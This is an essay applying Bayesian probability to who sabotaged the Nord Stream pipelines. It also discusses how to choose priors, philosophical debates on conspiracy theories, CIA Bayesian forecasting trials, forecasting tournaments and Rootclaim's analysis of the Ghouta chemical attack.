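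The case against Kuznetsov himself depends mainly on a passport. A driver collected people and diving gear from the yacht on 23 September 2022 and took them to Ukraine. One passenger showed Polish border guards a Ukrainian passport whose number belonged to a woman. An expert concluded that its photograph almost certainly showed the same man as the photograph in Kuznetsov's genuine passport. Kuznetsov's lawyer told the court that his client was an officer in a Ukrainian special forces unit at the time.

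His lawyers say he was in Ukraine when the bombs exploded, according to Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026). That does little to clear him, because the bombs had timers and the court thinks he had gone home three days earlier. An alibi for the two weeks of the voyage would be much stronger evidence.

The defence also says investigators found none of his DNA on the yacht, as h.ua's *Суд Гамбурга відхилив клопотання адвокатів Сергія Кузнєцова про закриття справи* (2026) reports. Suppose investigators had a 50% chance of finding it if he had been aboard. Its absence then halves the odds that he was there but hardly changes the odds that Ukraine was responsible, since another Ukrainian could have been aboard instead.

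The court considered it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered and directed the attack. It cited the explosives, the use of original identity documents with false details, the crew's professionalism and the political motive. Militarnyi's *German Court Says Ukraine Linked to Nord Stream Explosions* reported this as a statement that Ukraine was responsible. But where the court discussed the law of war, it treated an order from Ukrainian state bodies as an assumption. The four reasons favour a state over a private group but are much weaker evidence about which state was involved. The evidence for Ukraine in particular comes from the crew.

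Prosecutors named Ukraine in July 2026. They said Kuznetsov and six accomplices were military personnel who wanted to stop Russia from using gas revenue to pay for its war. This conclusion rests largely on evidence the court had already described, so it deserves little extra weight.

On 27 October 2026 the Hamburg court heard statements from two of Kuznetsov's former commanders. The *Financial Times* reported on the statements, and the Russian state-run site InoSMI published a translation, *Всплыла правда* (2026), with its own political remarks added. Colonel Roman Chervinskyi wrote that Kuznetsov received "direct orders" from him until October 2022. Both he and Colonel Yurii Semeniuk wrote that Kuznetsov had never left his post on his own initiative.

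If Kuznetsov was on the yacht, these statements suggest that he was there under orders, though they don't admit that anyone ordered the bombing. If he wasn't, his commanders could truthfully have written the same thing. The statements therefore count against a private group but hardly help to choose between Ukraine and Russia. The defence also had a reason to submit them, because it argued that his duty to keep military secrets made a fair trial impossible. We assume that the indictment and the statements together are twice as likely if Ukraine ordered the attack as if Ukrainians acted alone.

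### The estimate from 2022 to 2026

These are the assumptions behind the estimate. Only the ratios within each row matter, so a 10 for Ukraine and a 2 for Russia mean the evidence was five times as likely if Ukraine was responsible as if Russia was.

| Evidence | Russia | Ukraine | United States | Another state | Non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate of the explosives | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
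| Officials without evidence against Russia | 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Hersh's story | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| First reports about the yacht | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Swedish prosecutor's view | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Leaked warning | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Evidence in the court's decision | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Indictment and commanders' statements | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Applying them in order gives these probabilities, rounded to whole numbers:

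| Date | Russia | Ukraine | United States | Another state | Non-state group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 45% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| September 2022 | 58% | 13% | 19% | 6% | 4% |
| December 2022 | 40% | 22% | 20% | 11% | 7% |
| February 2023 | 36% | 20% | 27% | 10% | 6% |
| March 2023 | 20% | 45% | 15% | 6% | 14% |
| April 2023 | 22% | 48% | 16% | 6% | 7% |
| June 2023 | 7% | 80% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
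| December 2025 | 2% | 88% | 1% | Under 1% | 8% |
| December 2026 | 2% | 92% | 1% | Under 1% | 4% |

For December 2025, we removed two earlier items before adding the court's evidence. The first reports about the yacht described the same boat and traces of explosives as the court's evidence, so keeping them would have counted that evidence twice.

We also removed the early estimate of several hundred kilograms, because the court put each bomb at 14 kg or more, an amount a yacht could carry. An explosives expert told the Hamburg court that gas pressure then made the broken pipes thrash against the seabed, which tore them further. The expert counted six charges and the court in December had counted four, but six small charges would still fit on the yacht. Observers were right to use the early estimate in 2022, when it was the best they had, but they should no longer treat it as evidence that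 only a state with ships in the Baltic could have done this.

The prior matters much less in 2026 than it did in 2022. Someone who initially put 80% on Russia, and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, would now put about 8% on Russia and 87% on Ukraine.

### The case for Russia

People who still suspect Russia point out that one pipe of Nord Stream 2 survived, and that Putin soon offered to send gas through it. They also cite a Danish patrol boat that photographed the *SS-750*, a Russian naval ship that can carry a small submarine, near the site four days before the explosions. If such a sighting was three times as likely if Russia was responsible as if it wasn't, it raises the probability of Russian responsibility from 2% to 5%. The ratio shouldn't be much higher, because several navies operate in those waters and Russia had reason to watch its own pipelines.

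The main difficulty for this theory is the yacht *Andromeda*. If Russian divers did the work from a naval ship, somebody also had to arrange the yacht, the military explosives in its cabin and a crew member whose face matched a Ukrainian officer's. Russia could have recruited the crew or learned of a real Ukrainian plot and copied it. But each explanation requires a further assumption that no public evidence supports.

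The estimate depends on how hard such a deception would be. We assumed that the court's evidence was ten times as likely if Ukraine was responsible as if Russia was. Someone who thinks it was only twice as likely would put Russia at about 8%, or about 29% if they also started with a prior of 80% for Russia. A reasonable person could still seriously doubt that Ukraine was responsible, but would need both a very high prior for Russia and a belief that staging this trail was fairly easy.

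### How high the order went

Under our definition, an order from one officer with authority is enough for state involvement, so a 92% probability for Ukraine doesn't mean that the president probably approved the attack.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that a Ukrainian team was on the yacht. Meduza reports that investigators name Chervinskyi as the organiser. The commanders' statements support the claim that he was in the chain of command, but not that there was an order to attack the pipelines.

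The evidence about the next level, an agency, is vague. According to the broadcaster ZDF, the indictment alleges that Ukrainian state agencies commissioned the sabotage, but ZDF didn't specify which ones.

German investigators believe that the team acted under General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited in European Pravda's *Germany* (2026). The leaked warning of 2022 also pointed to the commander-in-chief. Zaluzhnyi denies involvement. Chervinskyi wrote that Kuznetsov never left his post without the commander-in-chief's permission. This may be a standard military phrase rather than confirmation of Zaluzhnyi's role, since Semeniuk's statement mentions only the permission of an immediate superior.

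President Volodymyr Zelenskyy also denies that Ukraine was involved. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had approved the plan, then ordered a halt after the CIA objected, but that Zaluzhnyi went ahead. If that is true, Zelenskyy encouraged the plot but did not direct the attack that took place. *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts* (Taha, 2026) reports that on 9 July 2026 Ukraine's prosecutor general repeated the denial and proposed a joint investigation with Germany. An innocent government would be somewhat more likely than a guilty one to make that offer, but a guilty one might also make it to get access to the evidence.

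Suppose there is an 80% chance that an agency approved the attack if an officer ordered it, a 70% chance that the commander-in-chief approved it if an agency did, and a 30% chance that the president then approved it and never withdrew his approval. If an officer did order the attack, the probability that all three approved it and the president never withdrew his approval is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 17%.

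| The order or approval came from at least... | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| a serving officer | 92% |
| an agency | 74% |
| the commander-in-chief | 52% |
| the president | 15% |

The three conditional figures are guesses about decisions that few public documents cover. Changing the last one from 30% to 60% would double the probability that the president was involved, even if the evidence about the yacht and its crew stayed the same.

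### The Manifold market and the trial

The forecasting site Manifold has a market on who was responsible for the explosions. Its users bet play money, so they lose little by being wrong. More than one answer can be correct, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%. If the market gave Ukraine 85% and the United States 25%, some traders might think that Washington helped Kyiv, or that knowing about a plot counts as responsibility. We can't compare such figures directly with ours, because we treat the suspects as alternatives. The market is a useful record of how opinion has changed, but its traders read the same news as everyone else, so we shouldn't count its price as further evidence.

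The trial is likely to produce better evidence, though slowly. On 27 October 2026 the court refused to end the case. In November witnesses described the yacht's route, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nordstream-Prozess* (2026). On 1 December a federal police officer testified about where the crew's alleged drivers had stayed, according to Lenta.ru's *Стали известны новые детали по делу о подрыве «Северных потоков»* (2026). This testimony could strengthen or weaken the case that the team was on the yacht, but it reveals little about who sent them.

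Two days later, Бойков and Костина (2026) reported in *Следствие подвели*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, that the trial would run until June 2027 and that the court had set no date for a verdict. A second suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravlev, is in custody in Croatia awaiting extradition to Germany. A Polish court had earlier refused to extradite him, citing a lack of evidence linking him to the attack.

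An acquittal could weaken or strengthen the case that Ukraine was responsible, depending on the judges' reasons. If they decide that Kuznetsov was not on the yacht, that case loses its best-documented link to the armed forces. On our figures, removing the court's evidence and restoring the first reports about the yacht would lower the probability that Ukraine was responsible from 92% to about 85%, and a finding that investigators had the wrong man should lower it further. But his lawyers also argue that blowing up Russian infrastructure may not have been a crime, according to Cyprus Mail's *Lawyers at start of Nord Stream trial* (2026). If the judges accepted that he took part but acquitted him because they considered the attack a lawful act of war, the case would be stronger.

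## Refusing to assign a prior

The estimates for the *Fitburg* and Nord Stream cases started from priors that nobody could look up, and many careful people would rather not make up such a number. Some demand proof before they will take an accusation seriously, and others dismiss it as a conspiracy theory. Some say the chance must be 50% because they have no idea, and some give a range. Parts of each position are defensible, but anyone who then says whether the accusation is probably true has used a prior, even if they haven't stated it.

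### The prior behind a verdict

If we know someone's verdict and how strong they think the evidence is, we can run Bayes' rule backwards to find their prior:

prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader accepts that a leaked document is 30 times as likely to appear if a state was behind a bombing as if it wasn't, but she still thinks the state probably wasn't responsible. Her posterior odds are below 1, so her prior odds were below 1 to 30, which is a probability below about 3%. She may have good reasons for a prior that low, but she can't say that she has no prior and is just waiting for better evidence.

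| Likelihood ratio she accepts | Her prior, if she still thinks the claim is less likely than not | Her prior, if she is still less than 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below 25% | Below 75% |
| 30 | Below 3% | Below 23% |
| 100 | Below 1% | Below 8% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.9% |

The same arithmetic applies to accusers. Someone who is 90% sure that a state was responsible, and whose only evidence is a motive with a likelihood ratio of 2, must have started with a prior of about 82%.

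The reader might reply that the document could be forged, so its ratio should be only 3. Her prior could then have been anything up to 25%. This is why it helps to ask people how strong they think the evidence is before arguing about their verdict.

No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. People who say their own government "would never do that" probably mean the chance is tiny, and evidence can raise a tiny prior. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a prior of one in 10,000 to about 9%.

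### Demanding proof

As a rule about when to accuse or punish, "no claim without proof" makes sense, and how sure we need to be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a false accusation costs C and letting a guilty state off costs D, we should accuse only when

probability of guilt > C / (C + D)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed one, the probability of guilt should be above 10/11, or about 91%, before anyone makes an accusation. A missed attack may be ten times as bad as a wasted inquiry, in which case the threshold for opening an investigation is about 9%. Someone who puts the probability at 30% should therefore investigate but not accuse.

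The International Court of Justice required a high standard of proof in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Mines off the Albanian coast had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the court said that such a serious charge against a state required more certainty than the evidence provided. It still held Albania responsible, because nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The judges' refusal to say who laid the mines doesn't oblige a historian to think Yugoslavia was innocent.

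Courts also limit the use of base rates about the defendant. Under Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors generally can't use a defendant's earlier crimes to argue that he is the sort of person who would commit this one, though they can use them for other purposes, such as showing a motive or a plan. The US Supreme Court explained the reason for such limits in *Michelson v. United States* (1948). It accepted that a bad record is relevant, but feared that jurors would give it too much weight and convict the defendant without fairly considering the charge.

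There are other reasons for the restriction. If detectives find their suspects by searching a file of convicted burglars, every suspect has a conviction, so a conviction doesn't help distinguish the guilty suspect from the innocent ones. The same problem arises if investigators look first at governments with a bad reputation. Punishing people for their records also weakens deterrence, since someone who expects to be convicted either way has less reason to obey the law. Similarly, a government that is blamed whether or not it was responsible may see little to gain from restraint.

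Legal systems differ in how strictly they limit evidence of a defendant's past conduct. Since 1995 American federal courts have allowed evidence of earlier sexual offences in sexual assault trials, and in England the Criminal Justice Act 2003 made it easier to use a defendant's record to show a tendency to commit similar crimes. Analysts and historians have less need of such limits because they can show how much weight they gave a government's record and can revise their estimate quickly, whereas a prisoner may wait years for an appeal.

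Classical statistics offers a more principled way to do without priors. Its users ask how often a test would mislead them and don't give the hypothesis a probability. Critics say this commits the base-rate fallacy. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews the argument between the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends the classical approach, and two critics, Howson and Achinstein. Dethier concludes that Howson misunderstood classical theory, and that Achinstein's version of the objection relies on largely undefended assumptions about what we care about when we evaluate a hypothesis, but doesn't find Mayo's positive arguments any more decisive.

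For covert operations, whether we need a prior seems to depend mainly on what we want to know. We don't need one to judge how well an inquiry tested an accusation. An analyst can honestly and usefully report only that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 30. Readers who want to know whether the state did it will then have to supply their own prior.

### Dismissing conspiracy theories as a class

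Almost every covert operation is a conspiracy in the ordinary sense, because it involves several people acting in secret. If conspiracy theories as a class deserved a very low prior, so would most accusations of covert state involvement. In the philosophical literature, generalists are suspicious of the whole class, while particularists want to judge each theory separately.

Generalists often cite Karl Popper, who attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that we explain a social event by finding the people who planned it. Popper accepted that conspiracies happen, but wrote that they are "not very frequent". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought that few succeed, and that social science should explain the unforeseen consequences of what people do.

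Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replies that nobody holds the theory Popper attacked, that every event results from a successful plot. Even people who see plots everywhere try to stop them, so they must believe that plots can fail. Even if that theory is false, many events could still result from successful plots, so Popper's argument gives us no reason to set a low prior for a particular accusation.

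Pigden also thinks the dismissive label protects conspirators. His example comes from the trial in Australia over *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. The lawyer Malcolm Turnbull suggested to Sir Robert Armstrong, Britain's cabinet secretary, that the government had let an earlier book be published because it wanted a friendly journalist to reveal an embarrassing spy scandal. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and said it was untrue. Pigden thinks it was probably true, because otherwise the government's lawyers would have been spectacularly incompetent. In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom* he argues that a policy of never believing conspiracy theories would be a "political disaster". He makes a good case against automatic dismissal, but it doesn't tell us how high the prior should be.

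Keeley is more suspicious of conspiracy theories than Pigden is, though he isn't a simple generalist. He hoped to show that we shouldn't believe in conspiracies whether or not they happen, as David Hume had done for miracles. But he concluded that no test can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance, because Watergate and Iran-Contra have all the features he lists as typical of the bad ones. He objects to theories that survive only because their supporters distrust more and more people. His extreme example is Holocaust denial. Conspirators who could fake the Holocaust could fake anything, so a denier has no good reason left to believe that the Second World War took place.

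This is a reason to lower the probability of an accusation as honest inquiries fail to support it, not to start low. Keeley also argues that government agencies are too leaky to keep an explosive secret for long. Like Grimes's model of leaks, that argument has little bearing on small plots. Most accusations are new when people first have to judge them, and Ross (2022) points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the tendency of secrets to leak doesn't rule out a large plot that began recently either, since investigations take time and the participants have reasons to keep quiet.

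Lee Basham, another particularist, doubts that the press and public officials would always expose a plot they knew about. Dentith illustrates Basham's idea of "toxic truths" with an imaginary editor who withholds proof that the government lied about the 9/11 attacks, because publishing it would destroy public trust and might cause unrest. If Basham is right, a lack of press coverage is weaker evidence against a plot than it seems. This argument, too, concerns the evidence and does not change the prior.

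A secret can also last because nobody reads the evidence carefully. A reader of *Conspiracy Theories as Agency Fictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments at the University of Cincinnati, where doctors gave cancer patients whole-body radiation between 1960 and 1971, partly with money from the US Defense Department. The doctors published some of their results in scientific journals from 1963. A 1966 paper listed seven patients with solid tumours, although earlier research had found that whole-body radiation didn't work well against those. An expert could have noticed that the radiation was probably not for the patients' benefit, but the scandal didn't break until 1971.

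Boudry defends a moderate generalism. He concedes that if "conspiracy theory" just means a theory about a conspiracy, suspicion of the whole class is plainly wrong, since most coups and political assassinations involve one. He would keep the term for theories whose supposed plotters are so clever that no evidence can count against the theory. He argues that events leave many separate traces. A murderer who wipes away his footprints still has to deal with his fingerprints, and a plot with many members leaves far more traces. If a diligent search finds nothing, we should doubt that there was a large plot. That is sound, but anyone who lowers the prior for this reason shouldn't count the missing traces again as evidence.

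Dentith's main objection to generalism is that it relies heavily on unnoticed beliefs about how common conspiracies are. People who think conspiracies are rare demand stronger evidence for them than for other explanations. They therefore accept few conspiracy theories, which makes conspiracies look rare. In *Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously* (2016), Dentith adds that generalists ignore the particular reasons why a conspiracy is sometimes the best explanation.

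Dentith (2016) argues in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* that the belief that conspiracies are rare often comes from a definition. The philosopher Pete Mandik excludes Watergate and Iran-Contra because they didn't stay secret, and other writers exclude any theory that the authorities have endorsed. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators confirm 300 of 1,000 accusations of secret plots. Reclassifying those 300 as history and calling only the rest "conspiracy theories" would lower the confirmed rate from 30% to zero without changing any of the investigators' findings.

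The murder of Alexander Litvinenko, who had accused the FSB of the 1999 apartment bombings, is Dentith's best example. Somebody put radioactive polonium in his tea in London in 2006. A British public inquiry concluded in 2016 that the FSB had directed the killing and that Putin had probably approved it, which Russia denies. A rival theory is that Russian dissidents killed him to incriminate Putin. Both theories involve a conspiracy, so a low prior for conspiracies doesn't help us choose between them.

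Dentith shows how much the prior matters by imagining a world in which 99% of people cheat on their partners and another in which 1% do. Suppose someone finds a hotel receipt with a likelihood ratio of 30 in favor of cheating. The probability of cheating rises from 99% to 99.97% in the first world and from 1% to 23% in the second. Views about how common conspiracies are in a country likewise affect how plausible a particular conspiracy claim seems. Dentith suggests that New Zealanders may find claims of a cover-up less plausible than Romanians do.

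Dentith also argues, with less support, that we usually set the prior for conspiracies too low. Dentith lists real plots and cover-ups, from the Gulf of Tonkin incident to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, but a list of confirmed cases can't give a frequency without a denominator. Dentith admits that the true frequency is an unanswered empirical question. The class is probably too mixed for any answer to be useful, since it includes surprise parties as well as coups. A rate for one kind of act is a better starting point than a rate for "conspiracies". For example, Levin's figures imply that the United States covertly intervened in 5.7% of elections.

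### Fifty-fifty

People who know nothing about an accusation sometimes say that the state either did it or didn't, so the probability is 50%. That is a high prior for most kinds of event, even though it sounds neutral. Someone who starts at 50% will reach 97% after one good piece of evidence, such as a document with a likelihood ratio of 30.

Defaulting to 50% also leads to contradictions. If any of three rival states could have carried out a bombing alone, someone who knows nothing about them might give each a 50% chance, but the probabilities of competing explanations can't add up to 150%. If she were offered three tickets, one for each state, that pay $100 if that state was responsible, she should consider $50 a fair price for each. She would then pay $150 for all three and get back at most $100.

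Dividing 100% equally among the suspects removes the contradiction, but the result depends on how we list them. With the five suspects in the Nord Stream case, Russia's share is 20%. If we replace "another state" with six named countries, there are ten suspects and Russia's share falls to 10%, although we have learned nothing about the explosions. An equal split makes sense only if we have reason to think the suspects are equally likely, as with the faces of a die.

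### A range in place of a number

The best case for refusing a single number is that the base rate is often uncertain. In a 1996 article on the base-rate fallacy, Koehler pointed out that researchers tended to give people a base rate and treat it as correct, while in real life someone has to decide which base rate is relevant. Gigerenzer, in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, a reply to Koehler, describes facing this problem on his way to an HIV test. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and at that rate a positive result would mean only a 4% chance of infection. But he belonged to several groups with different rates, and if the relevant group's rate were ten times as high, the chance would be about 28%.

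Another reply, *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996), suggests that people who seem to neglect a base rate may have a different reference class in mind. Levi complained that Koehler had paid too little attention to how precise a base rate is, and to the possibility that a probability judgment may be indeterminate. If we know only that states were behind between 1% and 20% of similar attacks, we have no grounds for preferring 7% to 12%. An imprecise probability keeps the whole range, which distinguishes this case from one in which thousands of solved attacks have put the rate at almost exactly 10%.

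Levi's *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* gives a further argument, about how people can justify changing their priors. Suppose one analyst starts with a prior of 1% and another with 20%. If either argues from their own number, they assume what the other disputes. To avoid this, they can both set aside their own numbers, leave the whole range open, and look for reasons to narrow it.

To update a range, we apply Bayes' rule to each end:

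| Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 43% |
| 30 | 23% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.6% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 widens the range from 19 percentage points to 65. In odds, the upper end stays about 25 times the lower one, whatever the evidence. Very strong evidence brings the percentages together only because both ends approach 100%. A range is therefore most useful when the evidence is moderate, since a single number would then hide the most disagreement.

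A range of priors can also be too wide to be useful. Someone who allows every probability between 0% and 100% will still allow all of them after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, because for any posterior, some prior leads to it. Like someone with a prior of zero, she can't learn from evidence. To learn anything, she has to rule out the most extreme priors, and for that she needs base rates or other background knowledge.

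The philosopher Adam Elga objects that ranges give poor guidance for action. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), he imagines two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. Someone who assigns the claim a single probability will always want at least one of the bets, since the first is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. But someone with a range of 23% to 88% can't say that either bet is favourable, so she might refuse both and miss the certain $5.

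Defenders of ranges can reply that she should plan for the two bets together. Elga doubts that this works. After she turns down the first bet, she has the same money and the same evidence about the claim as before, so it is hard to see why that refusal should require her to accept the second.

Elga's objection is a good reason not to act on a range alone, but the range is still useful. Suppose a government will impose sanctions only if it is at least 60% sure that a state was responsible. If the range is 3% to 43%, it should not impose them, and if the range is 91% to 99.6%, it should. The decision is open only if the range includes the threshold, as 23% to 88% does. Officials then have to settle on a single number and defend it, or look for more evidence. They can also work out how much more evidence they need. For example, one further independent item with a likelihood ratio of 5 would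 raise the lower end from 23% to 60%.

### False precision

Many people object that a figure such as 23% makes a guess look like a measurement. Readers do tend to remember the figure and forget the assumptions behind it, and a newspaper that quotes the figure may well leave out the range.

Expressing a probability in words can also hide disagreement about it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, later told a State Department official that he put the chance at about 65%. The official had thought it was much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had used numbers, they would have noticed the disagreement at once.

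Rounding removes some of the false precision from a prior. An analyst whose prior could be anything from 1% to 20% can say "about one in ten". Stating which assumption would change the answer most also helps, because critics can object to a specific assumption much more easily than to a phrase like "we cannot rule it out".

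## Whether the method gives accurate judgments

A rounded figure with stated assumptions is easier to criticise, but it can still be wrong. To measure the accuracy of Bayesian judgments about covert operations, we would need a large set of them and the truth in each case, which nobody seems to have assembled. The closest evidence comes from CIA trials in the 1960s and 1970s, forecasting tournaments, and a website that publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed events.

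### The CIA trials

In the trials that Zlotnick took part in, analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence. A computer stored the current odds and multiplied them by that ratio. The trials divided the work this way because some psychologists had found that people are better at appraising one item of evidence than at summing up many.

Zlotnick gives no accuracy figures, but a colleague, Fisk, does for one trial in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the chance of an attack in September. Their first answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate. They also listed the week's relevant events, such as the Soviets not calling up reserves, and judged how likely each event would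 be if an attack was coming and if it was not. Bayes' rule turned those judgments into a second estimate.

There was no attack, so lower estimates were more accurate. The Bayesian estimate was always below the intuitive one for five of the six analysts, and always above it for the sixth, who had started at 85%. All six were judging the same question, so this is close to a single result. Any method that lowered the analysts' estimates would have done as well.

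Fisk valued the Bayesian method for recording what each analyst had considered, but did not conclude that it gave better forecasts. Before the trial, analysts had accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and had no such record to check. Afterwards, they could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

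Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes longer trials that the CIA's Office of Political Research ran from 1974 to 1976. Analysts judged the chances of a major North Vietnamese offensive, a Sino-Soviet conflict and an Arab-Israeli war. They sent relevant reports to a coordinator, who returned a combined list without saying who had contributed what. Each analyst then rated the items alone. In Schweitzer's example, an analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria at 10%. Israel's finance minister then says the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80% likely if it isn't, so the estimate rises to 12%.

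None of the wars or offensives happened in the periods studied, and the Bayesian estimates moved towards the correct answer sooner than the analysts' intuitive estimates did. But Schweitzer admits that nobody could know the method's predictive value until it had been tested on a real outbreak of hostilities. Zlotnick had seen the same difficulty. If war breaks out in 2% of the periods studied, someone who always predicts peace will be right 98% of the time, and researchers would need to study about 1,000 periods to observe 20 wars.

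Both men acknowledge other problems. Zlotnick recalls that in 1962 Cuban refugees reported seeing objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba was likely to disbelieve the reports, and so had no reason to change his mind. President Kennedy's public warnings against putting missiles there posed a different problem. An analyst applying the method mechanically would reason that Kennedy was more likely to issue the warnings if missiles were on the way, and would raise the estimated probability of a shipment, although Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would make one less likely.

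Schweitzer found that a few analysts manipulated their ratings when they disliked the way the total was moving. In response, his office removed names from the Bayesian charts and gave analysts a separate chart for their hunches. Journalists also rarely report that nothing has changed, so the coordinator sometimes asked how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur.

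The method has done better where people could measure the likelihoods. Schweitzer describes its use to identify military units in photographs. Ten tanks might be common in one type of battalion and rare in another, and analysts could check such figures against known units. He also cites Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's study of whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve of the Federalist papers, essays from the 1780s defending the US Constitution. They compared how often each man used words such as "upon" and "whilst", and attributed all twelve to Madison, as most other scholars did.

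Who wrote an anonymous text is a question about a hidden past act, much like who planted a bomb. But Mosteller and Wallace had many pages known to be by each candidate author. No comparable record exists of how often guilty and innocent governments withhold their files.

### Forecasting tournaments

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over the possible outcomes of (probability given − result)²

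The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the results, where the result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. One of Fisk's analysts began with a 20% chance of a Soviet attack and an 80% chance of none. There was no attack, so that forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08. Another analyst, who began at 85%, scores 1.445. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and anyone who says 50% gets 0.5 whatever happens. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe.

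From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran tournaments in which five university-based teams forecast political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. The course covered comparison classes and base rates, as well as updating, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

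That is a modest gain. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.40 to 0.36, which is like assigning 58% instead of 55% to the right answer every time. But the gain was consistent over four years, and random assignment makes it hard to explain by differences between the people.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from base rates. In the first year, another group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, but not to use base rates. Its scores improved by 11%, compared with 10% for the group trained in probability. Trained forecasters that year also made more forecasts per question, which explained part of their advantage.

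The best evidence for base rates comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who reported using comparison classes were more accurate. But the researchers did not randomly assign the principles, so better forecasters may have been more likely to think of comparison classes. A reported principle can correlate with accuracy without affecting it. For example, forecasts that mentioned post-mortems were less accurate, probably because people review their reasoning after a mistake.

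Training was also only one reason the Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits teamwork, prediction markets, groups of the best forecasters, and better ways of combining forecasts as well.

These results may not carry over to covert operations. Tournament forecasters typically estimated things like whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They could usually look up how often such events had happened, and everyone knew the answer within months. A base rate for secret bombings leaves out any that were never exposed. Tournament forecasters could also revise their estimates as the deadline approached, and they saw their scores. Someone judging an old bombing may never find out whether they were right, and may be looking at evidence planted to mislead them. It seems reasonable to expect that comparison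 classes still help, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Rootclaim and the Ghouta attack

The entrepreneur Saar Wilf has spent years applying Bayes' rule in full to disputed events, according to *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. His website, Rootclaim, publishes the calculations. One of them, *Who carried out the chemical attack in Ghouta on August 21, 2013?* (2020), concerns rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin that killed hundreds of people in an opposition-held area outside Damascus. It gives a 96% probability that a rebel group, Liwa al-Islam, fired them.

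Most official and independent accounts instead attribute the attack to the Syrian government. The US government said the rockets came from territory held by the Syrian government. Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the evidence "strongly suggests" government forces were responsible, and its full report, *Attacks on Ghouta* (2013), documents the rockets and launchers only in the government's possession. A UN investigation confirmed that the rockets carried sarin (al-bab, *Denying the Obvious*), but the investigators had no mandate to say who fired them. The Syrian government denied responsibility.

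Rootclaim's estimate changes like this as it adds each item:

| Evidence | Probability that the Syrian army was responsible |
|---|---|
| Prior | 67% |
| Large amount of sarin, which the army was known to hold | 95% |
| Type of rocket | 95% |
| Videos that appear to show rebels firing such rockets | 69% |
| Launch location | 7% |
| Lack of published intelligence against the army | 3.6% |

Rootclaim considered the few earlier chemical attacks on civilians poor comparisons, and based its prior on motive alone rather than on a base rate. It judged that the army was twice as likely as the rebels to carry out such an attack.

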